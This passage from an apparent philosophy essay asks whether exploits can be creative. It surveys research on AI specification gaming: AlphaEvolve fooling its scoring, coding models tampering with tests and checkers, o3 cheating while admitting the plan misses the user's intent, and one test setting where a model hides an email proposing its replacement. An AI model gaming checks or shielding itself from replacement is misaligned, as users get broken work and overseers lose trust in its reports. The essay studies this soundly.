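Lindsay Brainard thinks this handles the torturer well but has trouble with other cases. Many kinds, such as political speeches, are neither good nor bad as kinds. Some objects also belong to both a good kind and a bad one. Brainard's example in *What is Creativity?* is certain electric shock devices, which are used in both medicine and torture. James Grant raises a different difficulty in *Creativity as an Artistic Merit*. Creativity helps make a novel or a painting good, but Grant denies that it makes an explanation any better.

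The radio raises another difficulty for Gaut. It was worthless as an oscillator, and nobody would have bought it as a radio. It was remarkable only as a sensor that arose without a designer, and only one other such sensor is known. If we can choose a kind that narrow, almost anything will be good of some kind.

### What improbability lets in

Brainard agrees with Hills and Bird that creative things can be morally bad, useless or harmful overall. But she thinks they overlook that creativity always has epistemic value, the value of knowledge and understanding. She tests this on one of their own examples, Nikola Tesla's idea for a camera that would photograph thoughts. Tesla believed that a thought produces an image on the retina. He was wrong, and the camera led nowhere. In working out the idea, though, he came to understand how such a camera would be possible if his belief were true.

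Brainard concludes that creativity is a kind of successful exploration. The explorer acts deliberately, doesn't follow a formula, and discovers something new to them. A murderer who invents a way of stalking victims and a detective who anticipates it may gain the same understanding, even though their actions differ morally.

On this account, only agents can be creative, so whether the radio is creative depends on whether it counts as an agent. But the account also offers a standard of value that we can apply without settling that question. The radio meets it because Bird and Layzell learned from it that a circuit can acquire a sense its designers never gave it. Nobody learns anything from the program that prints a 100-digit number. If someone did, because the number had an unsuspected property, calling the program creative would seem less absurd.

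Dorin and Korb's definition can measure how far a procedure departs from earlier ones, but it can't distinguish a departure that reveals something from one that is merely unlikely. Its advantage is that its verdict on the radio would have been the same if nobody had thought of sensors. Brainard's standard lacks this advantage unless it counts what people *could* have learned from the circuit as well as what they did learn.

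Epistemic value is also easy to find. Researchers learned something from the boat's loop and the hallucinated Oracle too. If that is enough, nearly every exploit that anyone investigates will meet the value requirement. The requirement would still exclude meaningless numbers, but it would give us no reason to rank an oscillator above a radio that was mistaken for one.

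## Mathematical problems solved as worded but not as meant

Sensor researchers learned something from the evolved radio only because somebody saw that it was relevant to their question. A theorem's value seems to depend less on its audience, since the theorem is true whether or not anyone wanted it. A mathematical solution might therefore keep some value even if it answers the question as written but not as the author meant it.

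### A record cap set and an impossible area

In the card game Set, each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, in every feature, they are all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have n features instead of four. In 2023 they knew the exact answer only for n up to six.

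Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, worked on the problem with FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. A language model wrote short programs that ranked the cards. A fixed procedure went down each ranking and kept every card that didn't complete a set with those already kept, and the program's score was the number of cards kept. The best programs were given back to the language model as examples to improve on.

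Four of 140 runs found 512 cards with eight features that contain no set, more than anyone had managed before. A related search raised the lower bound on the growth rate, which is roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each extra feature, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. That looks tiny, and the best upper bound was still 2.756, but it was the largest improvement in 20 years. (Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, puts the lower bound from 2002 at 2.217.)

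As long as the checking code is sound, a high score here means a large cap set, which is what the mathematicians wanted. But this kind of search keeps any program that scores well, including one that fools the checking code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, on 67 problems. It improved several records, but it also showed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", finding loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions.

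One of their problems asks how few triangles a large graph can contain. A graph with lines joining half of all pairs of points need not contain any, but one with two thirds of the pairs joined must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Alexander Razborov had already proved the minimum for every share of joined pairs, and between one half and two thirds it follows a curve that bulges upward. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs to trace the whole curve. The researchers plotted each graph as a point, connected neighbouring points with straight lines and scored AlphaEvolve on the area under those lines, with smaller areas scoring better.

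A straight line joining two points on a curve that bulges upward passes below the curve. Halfway between the two densities, at 7/12, the line is at 1/9, or about 0.111, but by Razborov's formula no graph can go below about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and got a smaller area than the true minimum. The researchers had deliberately not told it what problem it was solving, so it could not detect that this was cheating. They replaced the straight lines with a rule based on how fast the minimum can change, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

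The researchers noticed the mistake because the score was better than a theorem allows. On an open problem, the same score might have been mistaken for a discovery, at least until somebody examined it.

A loose checker can also score the right answer below an exploit. In a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented, a player questions three guards, some of whom may lie, to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that logically guarantees the prize. But the cheap language models playing the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions, so it earned only $83 on average. AlphaEvolve kept rewording the questions and eventually got the full $110 by manipulating the guards into dropping their roles.

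### Erdős problem 124

In these cases the problem was clear and the scoring misrepresented it. Sometimes the wording of the problem is itself at fault.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. AI companies now use the collection as an informal benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026.

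Problem 124 starts with a set of bases, all whole numbers of at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, 24 = 16 + 7 + 1.

Erdős asked this in two versions. The harder one, from a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Li, requires that the bases have no common factor and allows only powers above some minimum exponent, which excludes 1. Erdős left out these restrictions in two problem collections from 1997. Each base then supplies a 1, since any base to the power zero is 1.

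In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the unrestricted version to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. Within hours it had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The idea behind the solution is short:

- Take the powers in increasing order. Suppose that those used so far add up to S and can make every whole number up to S.
- If the next power, M, is at most S + 1, adding it to the existing sums makes every number up to S + M, with no gap. This is the step behind a known result called Brown's criterion.
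- The fractions guarantee that M is small enough. If dᵉ is the next unused power of base d, the powers of d already used add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1). That is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1), because M is the smallest unused power. Adding over all the bases gives S ≥ M − 1.

With 3, 4 and 7, the three 1s can be added to make every positive whole number up to 3. Including the power 3 extends this to 6, including 4 extends it to 10, and so on. The argument covers every positive whole number, which is more than Erdős asked for. Without the 1s, it fails immediately because no sum equals 1, 2, 5 or 6. The harder problem is whether such gaps eventually stop, and the proof doesn't help with that.

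Mathematicians discussed the result in the Lean community's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard, who works on putting mathematics into Lean, wanted two checks before "everyone goes crazy": that the formal statement was right, and that nobody had solved the problem already. (The second check matters. Four weeks later, as Quanta Magazine reports, two young enthusiasts announced an AI solution to problem 333, and within hours somebody pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977. They soon had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof of that one. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI on its own.)

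Bloom confirmed that the proof of problem 124 was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. But he called the problem "very easy", at the level of a mathematics competition, and pointed out that the proof did not address the original, harder version. In a comment quoted on Hacker News, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly used 124 as an example of a new kind of "low-hanging fruit", problems that are unexpectedly easy because their wording is flawed.

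### What a proof checker can't check

Lean's check leaves essentially no doubt that the theorem is true, but it can't show whether the theorem is the one Erdős cared about. Erdős wrote the question down, Bloom put it on the website, and somebody translated the website's wording into Lean. Buzzard suspected the translation. However, Alexeev believed that his formal statement was faithful to the page, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, and Bloom's verdict supports him. If anything went wrong, it was probably when Erdős wrote the question down, a step that no software checks.

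More exact calculation also wouldn't have prevented every exploit in AlphaEvolve's problems. On another problem, AlphaEvolve proposed wildly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in numerical integration. More exact calculation would have stopped that, but it wouldn't have helped with the triangles, because the area under the straight lines was the wrong thing to measure.

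People who use these tools therefore work on the problem statement themselves. For problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", as quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". A checker that accepts only true theorems makes f reliable, but somebody still has to judge whether f matches g.

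### Asking an author who has died

The plasma physicists could tell DeepMind that they didn't want their coils strained, but Erdős died in 1996, a year before the two collections came out, so he couldn't correct them in print.

Bloom considered whether Erdős knew the easy argument, had the harder version in mind and "simply miswrote" it. He called this "pure speculation" and pointed out against it that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. In that case Erdős might have meant the 1997 wording literally, without realising how easy he had made the problem. The proof would then answer exactly the question he asked, though it would not be what he hoped for.

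One could instead consider why Erdős posed problems. Timothy Chow, another participant in the Lean discussion, thinks Erdős is famous for choosing problems whose solutions would probably yield tools for overcoming common difficulties. A solution that follows from an existing criterion yields no such tool, whichever version Erdős intended. Considering his purpose is a better guide than guessing at a slip of the pen, but easier to abuse. If mathematicians may replace any disappointing question with a more fruitful one, they are asking their own questions instead of recovering Erdős's intent. Bloom often has to make this distinction, since Erdős was sometimes ambiguous and Bloom chooses the most sensible reading for the site.

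The line between a problem as worded and as meant can be hard to draw even when the wording is precise. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The Lean package index Reservoir includes a computer-checked version of a one-page disproof of this formula by L. Alpöge. According to the entry's description, the result is weaker than showing that the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. The formula could therefore be false even if its main idea, that the exponent approaches 1, were true. For example, if the true exponent were 1 + 1/√(log log n), it would eventually exceed the exponent in Erdős's bound for every C, but it would still approach 1 as n grew.

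Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear the obscure problems from his website and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". By that standard the proof of 124 was a success, because it removed an easy problem from among the hard ones. As with the Traveller fleets, the result was less useful to another group, in this case people who count solved Erdős problems to measure AI, because the count doesn't show which version of a problem the AI solved.

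### Easy, misdirected or useful

Bloom comes closest to calling the proof uncreative. He suspected that the problem had already appeared in some competition, perhaps without Erdős's name on it, and was therefore in Aristotle's training data. But he objects that the proof was easy and possibly not new. He doesn't say that Erdős's different intent makes it worthless.

Mathematicians would presumably have admired the solution to the unrestricted question if it had required a deep new method, even if Erdős had left out the restrictions by accident. They clearly reward depth. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics to refute the unit distance conjecture, which most of them had believed. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*. An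 author's intent therefore seems to matter less in mathematics than it did for the racing boat. Intent helps to explain why a question was worth asking, but a good enough answer to a different question can also be valuable.

The step from Brown's criterion to the problem is so short that the proof shows little creativity, whichever question Erdős meant. On Livingston's account, the proof might count as slightly creative, since it was an effective means to its end and nobody seems to have applied the criterion to this problem before. Nobody in the Lean discussion quite calls the proof creative but aimed at the wrong question, though Tao does call the solved version the "weaker" one. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev was much more enthusiastic, and announced that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute".

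The third possibility, that the proof was a useful correction of the question, is the most convincing. Joseph Myers noted in the same discussion that an open problem can be much easier as worded than its author intended, and that mathematicians can then reword it to keep the idea and block the easy argument. Another participant welcomed Aristotle's work for leaving a "greater density of interesting problems". The proof of 124 also shows exactly what the missing restriction does, because the whole argument depends on having the number 1. Its truth alone would give it very little value, since a computer can easily produce true statements that nobody wants.

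AlphaEvolve's results corrected the researchers more clearly in a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew every pair of constants for which a certain inequality holds, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out all the others. It couldn't rule out as many as they expected. For polynomials of degree five, they had believed that one constant had to be at least 0.6 when the other was zero, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that about 0.543 was enough. They had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician, Tang, later proved the improved inequality. The result was useful because AlphaEvolve kept to the wording of the problem, which was correct, even though the researchers had misjudged what it implied.

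## Coding agents that pass tests: changing the intent while the exploit stays the same

An exact answer to a badly worded question can still interest mathematicians, but people who ask a language model for software are less forgiving because they want to use the result. They often judge the code with automatic tests, which run it on a few inputs and compare its output with the expected answers. A model can sometimes pass the tests without doing the task. The code then has high f, the test result, but low g, the code's worth to someone who wanted working software.

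In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this gap. A model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, but it can also tamper with the problem or with the program that checks the answer. The researchers record separately whether the check passes, f(x), and whether the arithmetic solves the original problem, g(x). A solution is a hack if it passes the check without solving the problem, so that f(x) = 1 and g(x) = 0.

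### Eight opportunities to cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner looked for this behaviour in a wider range of tasks. They gave language models eight, five of which involve no coding.

| Setting | What counts as specification gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving the feedback link to friendly customers more often than to hostile ones |
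| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the model itself |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, scoring revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
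| Multiple choice between actions | Picking a bad action that the prompt links to high reward |

Every model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also tested OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Models gamed tasks much more often after they were trained to reason at length. Developers teach this by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after this training, and the rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others. Letting a model reason for longer also raised the rate slightly. Telling models not to use the specific exploit almost eliminated it in the sales task but had less effect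 in the programming tasks. Outside an experiment, a user would rarely know which exploit to forbid.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because a model told that a certain wrong answer will score well might reasonably take this as a hint about what the person wants. The researchers accept that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of them at least one model rarely used the exploit.

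Newer models still do this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same software. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. The two estimates differ only in the standard of success applied to the same behaviour.

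### Identical programs, different requests

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed what programs were supposed to do without changing the programs themselves. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a small language model on pairs of requests and programs. Each program passed the one test shown in the request without solving the problem. A second version of the training data kept the same programs but added a sentence to each request, asking for code that would pass the test and fail on other inputs.

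The researchers then gave both trained models ordinary requests. The model trained with the extra sentence solved more problems and cheated less than the one trained without it. With two of the four sentences they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. Adding an irrelevant instruction, such as one about which programming language to avoid, worked much less well. Apparently, training a model on hacks that the prompt asks for makes it less likely to learn to hack in response to every request.

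The best-known use of this method, "inoculation prompting", is in work that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic released in November 2025. As Jose and Stastny (2026) describe it in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by trying to subvert oversight. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not begin to misbehave elsewhere.

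Jose and Stastny got the same result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also did worse on tests of general conduct, such as whether they would frame a colleague to gain influence. Models trained with the instruction "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" cheated too, but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat.

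Teaching models in general that cheating is fine didn't have this effect. Jose and Stastny first trained other copies on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. One of the documents retells the story of the racing boat. Afterwards, the models' answers favored reward hacking, even when challenged, but once these models learned to cheat, they behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Their scores for bad conduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

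The evidence for inoculation is mixed. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute trained a model six times with different instructions. It learned to cheat every time, soonest when they asked it to and latest when they told it not to. But models given inoculating instructions behaved worst on two of their tests. In the comments on their post, a reader and the person replying agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. *Conditional misalignment*, another 2026 paper, warns that common interventions can hide such misbehaviour until something in a later prompt triggers it.

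### Whether one sentence can make a program valuable

Only the request changes in the experiment by Wichers and colleagues. Each program and its test result stay the same, so f(x) is fixed. If the request expresses what someone wants, g(x) rises from low to high. So if value depends on intent, one sentence from the user can make the same program valuable or worthless.

The experiment doesn't quite show this happening, because the researchers had no use for the hacks under either wording. They changed the stated aim by asking for bad code, but their purpose was still to get a model that writes good code. The program's worth changes only if the person asking for the hack really wants it. For example, a developer who suspects that a set of tests is too weak might be delighted with a useless program that passes them all, because it would show what the tests miss.

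The user's sentence can't change the program's length or speed, but it can change the program's usefulness, because usefulness depends on what somebody needs. A plausible wrong answer loses a student marks in an exam, but a teacher needs one when writing a multiple-choice question. The teacher's need makes the answer useful without changing the answer itself, and the program's worth seems to change in the same way.

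It is harder to accept that the sentence could determine whether the program is *creative*. Suppose the same model finds the same program in the same way for two users, one who wanted working software and one who wanted to find gaps in the tests. If a creative product has to be valuable to the person who asked for it, only the second user's program can be creative. That seems wrong if creativity depends at all on how the program was produced. Livingston's account gives a better answer because it evaluates a means relative to its end. The program is equally effective for both users as a way of passing the tests, even though only the second user has any use for that.

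Even a sincere request doesn't settle how to judge an exploit if fulfilling it affects other people. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a benchmark in which its model found an unanticipated way to help a customer. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but Anthropic praised it as "creative problem solving" and added that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking. The solution was useful to the customer, though perhaps not to the business whose policy it got around. When Anthropic made explicit that the policy was meant to rule out indirect as well as direct changes, the model stopped using the loophole.

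Another difficulty is that a request can contradict itself. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to conflict with the task description, so any program that passed had to violate the description. The loosest instruction told models to follow the description *and* pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed had done half of what the user asked, and it isn't obvious which half the user would have given up. On one set of problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under this instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop and report flawed tests.

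But the contradiction doesn't explain most of the cheating. GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still cheated more than 85% of the time when given a version of the instruction that left out the demand to pass all the tests. With that version, the description was clearly what mattered to the user.

Adding a sentence to the instructions can also change what a model does without changing what anybody wants. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which the instructions forbade agents to force their way past a faulty test, and 4 of 68 agents did so anyway. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. The added sentence was about f, since it described how the system would score the code. The rule against cheating still applied, so g was the same, and the extra cheating was worth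 no more to the user than before.

### Familiar shortcuts

A simpler problem is that most of these exploits aren't new, so a user who asks for one can make it valuable but not original.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four strategies and call three of them "creative workarounds" because those three comply with the ban on changing the tests. But the same few strategies turned up in model after model, and in one set of problems the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests. Changing the tests is like altering an answer key, which isn't a creative idea even if nobody in the class has done it before.

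Khalifa and colleagues traced one such shortcut to the training data. They trained models on 15,599 solutions produced by another model, o4-mini. All of the solutions passed the check, but about 1.2% did so by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model cheated in 96% of its answers, almost always by tampering with the checker. The same model had not learned to cheat when trained without these examples. A smaller model that never saw the examples also learned to cheat, but it did so by changing the problem.

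The model trained on examples of cheating probably fails Livingston's condition, because it learned its shortcut from another model's solutions. The smaller model may satisfy it, having reached its shortcut independently as Debbie Brill did with her high jump, unless the idea appeared in its earlier training. Neither shortcut was new to the world. Khalifa and colleagues describe both as already documented "rather than novel".

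Agents can also copy a method but write new code for it. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, but they were not innovators, because they had taken the method from someone else.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, goes further and calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut", "not a sign of intelligence". Gui gave coding models 20 hard problems from large software projects, after removing every copy of the solutions from the environment. Nearly all the models searched for a solution anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and different models searched in similar ways. Gui couldn't inspect the models' training, so the study doesn't prove where they learned to search. But looking for an answer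 that isn't there seems more like a habit learned elsewhere than a new idea about the problem. That doesn't settle whether the models lack intelligence, since intelligent people have habits too.

Under Simonton's formula, asking for a familiar exploit adds little to its creativity. Suppose a model is very likely to try cheating first (p = 0.9) and has good reason to expect it to work (v = 0.9). If the user asks for working software, u is 0, so the exploit's creativity is 0. If the user asks for a way past the tests, u is 1, but the creativity is still only 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In several of the inoculation experiments, the instructions described the available hacks, which left the model even less to discover.

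Unlike a familiar exploit, a truly new way past a set of tests would seem to meet the standard definition of creativity if the user wanted a model to find one. METR has seen models cheat in increasingly sophisticated ways, and it can take an expert to tell a clever optimization from a hack.

### "No", ten times out of ten

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program. The model produced a plan to get a high score without doing the work. METR then asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

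Neither the racing boat nor the evolved radio could have given such an answer. METR points out that the program playing CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. The radio was ten transistors and some switches. Each optimizer's only information about what its designers wanted was the score. A language model has learned a lot about what people usually want from software, and it can also read the request.

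This matters for the idea that a creator's own verdict should count. For the boat, only its score could count as its verdict. With o3, there is also an answer about g, which contradicts the score. This difference holds whether or not o3 has intentions, because a system can carry usable information about what a person wants without wanting anything itself.

Code that fails on real data is equally useless to its user whether or not the model can recognise the failure. But the answer weakens the usual explanation of exploits, that an optimizer faithfully pursues a badly written objective because nobody told it what the designer meant. When METR told o3 to solve one task in the intended way, or not to cheat, the instructions made almost no difference and the model still cheated in most runs. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs in which METR presented the task as helping scientists with research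 that had real-world consequences.

There are two reasons for caution about what o3 knew. METR asked its question after o3 had produced the plan, so the answer doesn't show that the same information influenced the choice of plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating *was* what the user wanted. METR suggests that models may treat some of its tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. In those cases o3 would have been mistaken about g, which is closer to the boat's situation.

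Information about what a user wants can also prevent an exploit. Zhong and colleagues gave models a way to stop and ask for human help when they found an error in the task, and GPT-5's cheating on one set of problems fell from 54% to 9%. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate cheat successfully 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. These attempts failed the tests, but anyone who wanted working software would have been glad to have the report.

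## Whether "uncreative by definition" is a finding or a choice of words

Someone who wanted working software might say that a program that only cheats its tests is uncreative by definition. Written out in full, the reasoning is short:

1. A creative solution must be valuable.
2. A solution's value is its worth by the designer's intent.
3. An exploit has no worth by the designer's intent.
4. Therefore no exploit is creative.

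The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 3 is safe enough if "exploit" covers only solutions like the boat's loop, though if the term is used more widely, the plasma controller that strained its machine would be an exception. People who admire exploits can accept premise 1, the value criterion, and replace only premise 2 with something like "a solution's value is its effectiveness at raising the score", which is how Livingston's view applies to the boat. With that one change, the lagoon loop has value and the argument against it fails, so the argument depends on premise 2.

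The usual examples in favour of the value criterion don't support premise 2. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research*, a philosophical paper on definitions of creativity, repeats one from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick: 7,363,474 is an original answer to "How much is 12 + 12?", but it would be confused to call it creative. A teacher would mark that answer wrong, and it is no use to anyone who needs the sum. An exploit is more like a wrong answer that the marking scheme accepts. Because Mednick's nonsense answer fails by every standard, it can't show whether the marking scheme or the purpose of the exam is the standard that matters. If, as Hills and Bird argue, nonsense lacks more than value, the example may not support even premise 1.

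In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes argue that psychologists define creativity as they do largely because the definition suits experiments. An experimenter can define value as helping to solve the problem set in the experiment, which makes the criterion easy to apply. The person who sets the problem usually also decides how to judge the answers, so it is easy to overlook a gap between the score and what that person intended.

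### The mirror argument

A similar argument leads to the opposite conclusion. In this argument, whatever a domain's gatekeepers admit is creative, and they have admitted this exploit, so it is creative. The first premise comes from a strict reading of the systems model. Colin quotes Csikszentmihalyi's claim that van Gogh's creativity "came into being" when enough art experts felt that his paintings had something important to contribute.

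Colton, Cook and colleagues, in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, explain how an expert's word could have this power. Saying "I pronounce you husband and wife" in the right setting makes two people married. Colton and colleagues believe that authorities can sometimes make a person creative in the same way, for example when Nicholas Serota, the long-time director of the Tate galleries, calls an artist unusually creative. Authorities can also make software *uncreative* by declaring it so.

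The comparison with marriage is weak. A registrar's words marry people because the law gives registrars that power, and nobody has given museum directors a similar power over creativity. Serota can persuade people that an artist is creative, but that doesn't make it true. Colton and colleagues answer that "X is creative" is short for "most people agree that they perceive X to be creative", so persuading enough people would make it true. But this leaves it unclear what those people perceive. If each of them perceives only that most people agree, nobody has any reason to agree.

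Each side guarantees its verdict by choosing whose opinion counts. Suppose the organisers of a NetHack competition gave a creativity prize to the agent that hallucinated the Oracle. Nothing about the agent's behaviour could show that they were wrong under the mirror argument, or that they were right under the original argument as long as the designers had no use for the behaviour.

### What kind of definition it is

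Whether premise 2 needs evidence, and of what sort, depends on what kind of definition it is.

In a *stipulative* definition, somebody states how they will use a word. Such a definition can't be false, though it can be confusing or inconsistent. If premise 2 is a stipulation, no evidence counts for or against it, and "no exploit is creative" reflects only how the speaker uses the word. Colin takes roughly this view of all definitions, calling them a matter of convention, not fact. He considers asking researchers to replace the word "creativity" with more precise ones, but thinks its cachet makes that unrealistic.

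A *descriptive* definition reports how people already use a word, so their usage can refute it. Hills and Bird imagine an opponent who admits that the same trait gave William Herschel his good and bad astronomical ideas, but reserves the word "creativity" for the good ones. They argue that if English reserved the word in that way, "a creative but worthless theory" would sound like "a married bachelor", and it doesn't. "A creative way to score points without racing" also makes sense, which is evidence against premise 2 as a description of English.

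"Creative accounting" also makes sense, but largely as a joke that depends on people expecting "creative" to be a compliment. So the test refutes the claim that creative things are valuable by definition, but not the weaker claim that people normally expect them to be.

People adopt an *explication*, such as Livingston's, because it is useful for inquiry, so it should be judged by its usefulness. Colin notes that other researchers have collected 124 definitions of life and 72 of intelligence, and that having so many has done no obvious harm to biology or artificial intelligence. He thinks creativity research is more vulnerable because its central claims take the form "creativity correlates with x", and such claims are vague if nobody can tell creative things from uncreative ones.

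Premise 2 would separate creative from uncreative solutions in an awkward place. Someone studying which search methods produce new solutions would have to remove the exploits from the data, even though the same search produced them. The findings could also change if a designer changed their mind. An engineer choosing a solution does need to know how well it serves the designer's intent, but can ask that without mentioning creativity.

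The word "uncreative" is also ambiguous. *Defining Creativity* argues that a full definition of creative ideas must also define uncreative ones. Under Simonton's formula, an idea can score zero because it is useless or because, like a reinvented wheel, it isn't original. Calling an exploit uncreative groups it with the reinvented wheel, even though people are discussing the exploit because it is odd.

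A fourth possibility is what the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a *persuasive definition* in 1938. It keeps the praise or blame that a word carries but changes what the word applies to. In one of his examples, people use "cultured" to praise those who are widely read and know the arts. Someone who cares more about imagination says that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping his listeners will transfer their admiration to that quality. "True" and "real" are often signs of a persuasive definition.

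The claim "That isn't real creativity, it's only gaming the score" fits the pattern. Listeners still admire creativity but stop admiring exploits, without having heard a reason to. An enthusiast who says that real creativity means breaking rules nobody knew existed is doing the same thing in favour of exploits. Assessing either definition means asking what deserves praise. One argument for premise 2 is that praising exploits might encourage people to build systems that produce more of them. An argument against it is that other people's needs matter too, and someone else may have a good use for a result the designers don't want.

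Paul and Stokes regard creativity as a "praise concept", but they don't adopt the designer's standard as a result. They conclude that a creative thing must come from the right kind of process, one that involves an agent. In their example, someone explaining why they call a Jackson Pollock painting creative will probably describe how he dripped and threw the paint. They don't mention in this example whether the result was what anyone had asked for.

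### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for arguments of this kind in *Verbal Disputes*. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on whether "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, which he is, or being in front of it, beside it and behind it, which he isn't. The people arguing about this agree on where the man and the squirrel went, and disagree only about what "go round" means.

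Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about words by banning the key word and checking whether the parties can still state a disagreement. People arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer usually can, because they disagree about what he did. If they are arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that they have nothing left to disagree about.

Suppose a delivery company uses an optimizer to plan its routes, and the objective is the share of parcels that the company's computer records as on time. The optimizer finds a plan that sends parcels through a disused depot, which gives each one a new deadline. Recorded punctuality rises from 91% to 99.8%, but the average parcel arrives a day later than before. Ruth, an engineer, calls the plan creative. Sam, her manager, says it is uncreative by definition because the company has no use for it.

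Now ban "creative", along with near-synonyms such as "inventive". Ruth and Sam agree that nobody had thought of the depot, that the plan scores 99.8%, and that it is worth less than nothing to the company. They may still disagree about other things:

| What may remain | The disagreement without the word | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Does the plan show that the search is good at finding unusual routes? | Correct the deadline rule and run the search again |
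| Keeping the result | Should the company delete the plan or save it as a test case? | See whether later planners find the same loophole |
| What to reward | Should the company pay for more searches that try strange routes? | Count the useful routes and the exploits that such searches produce |

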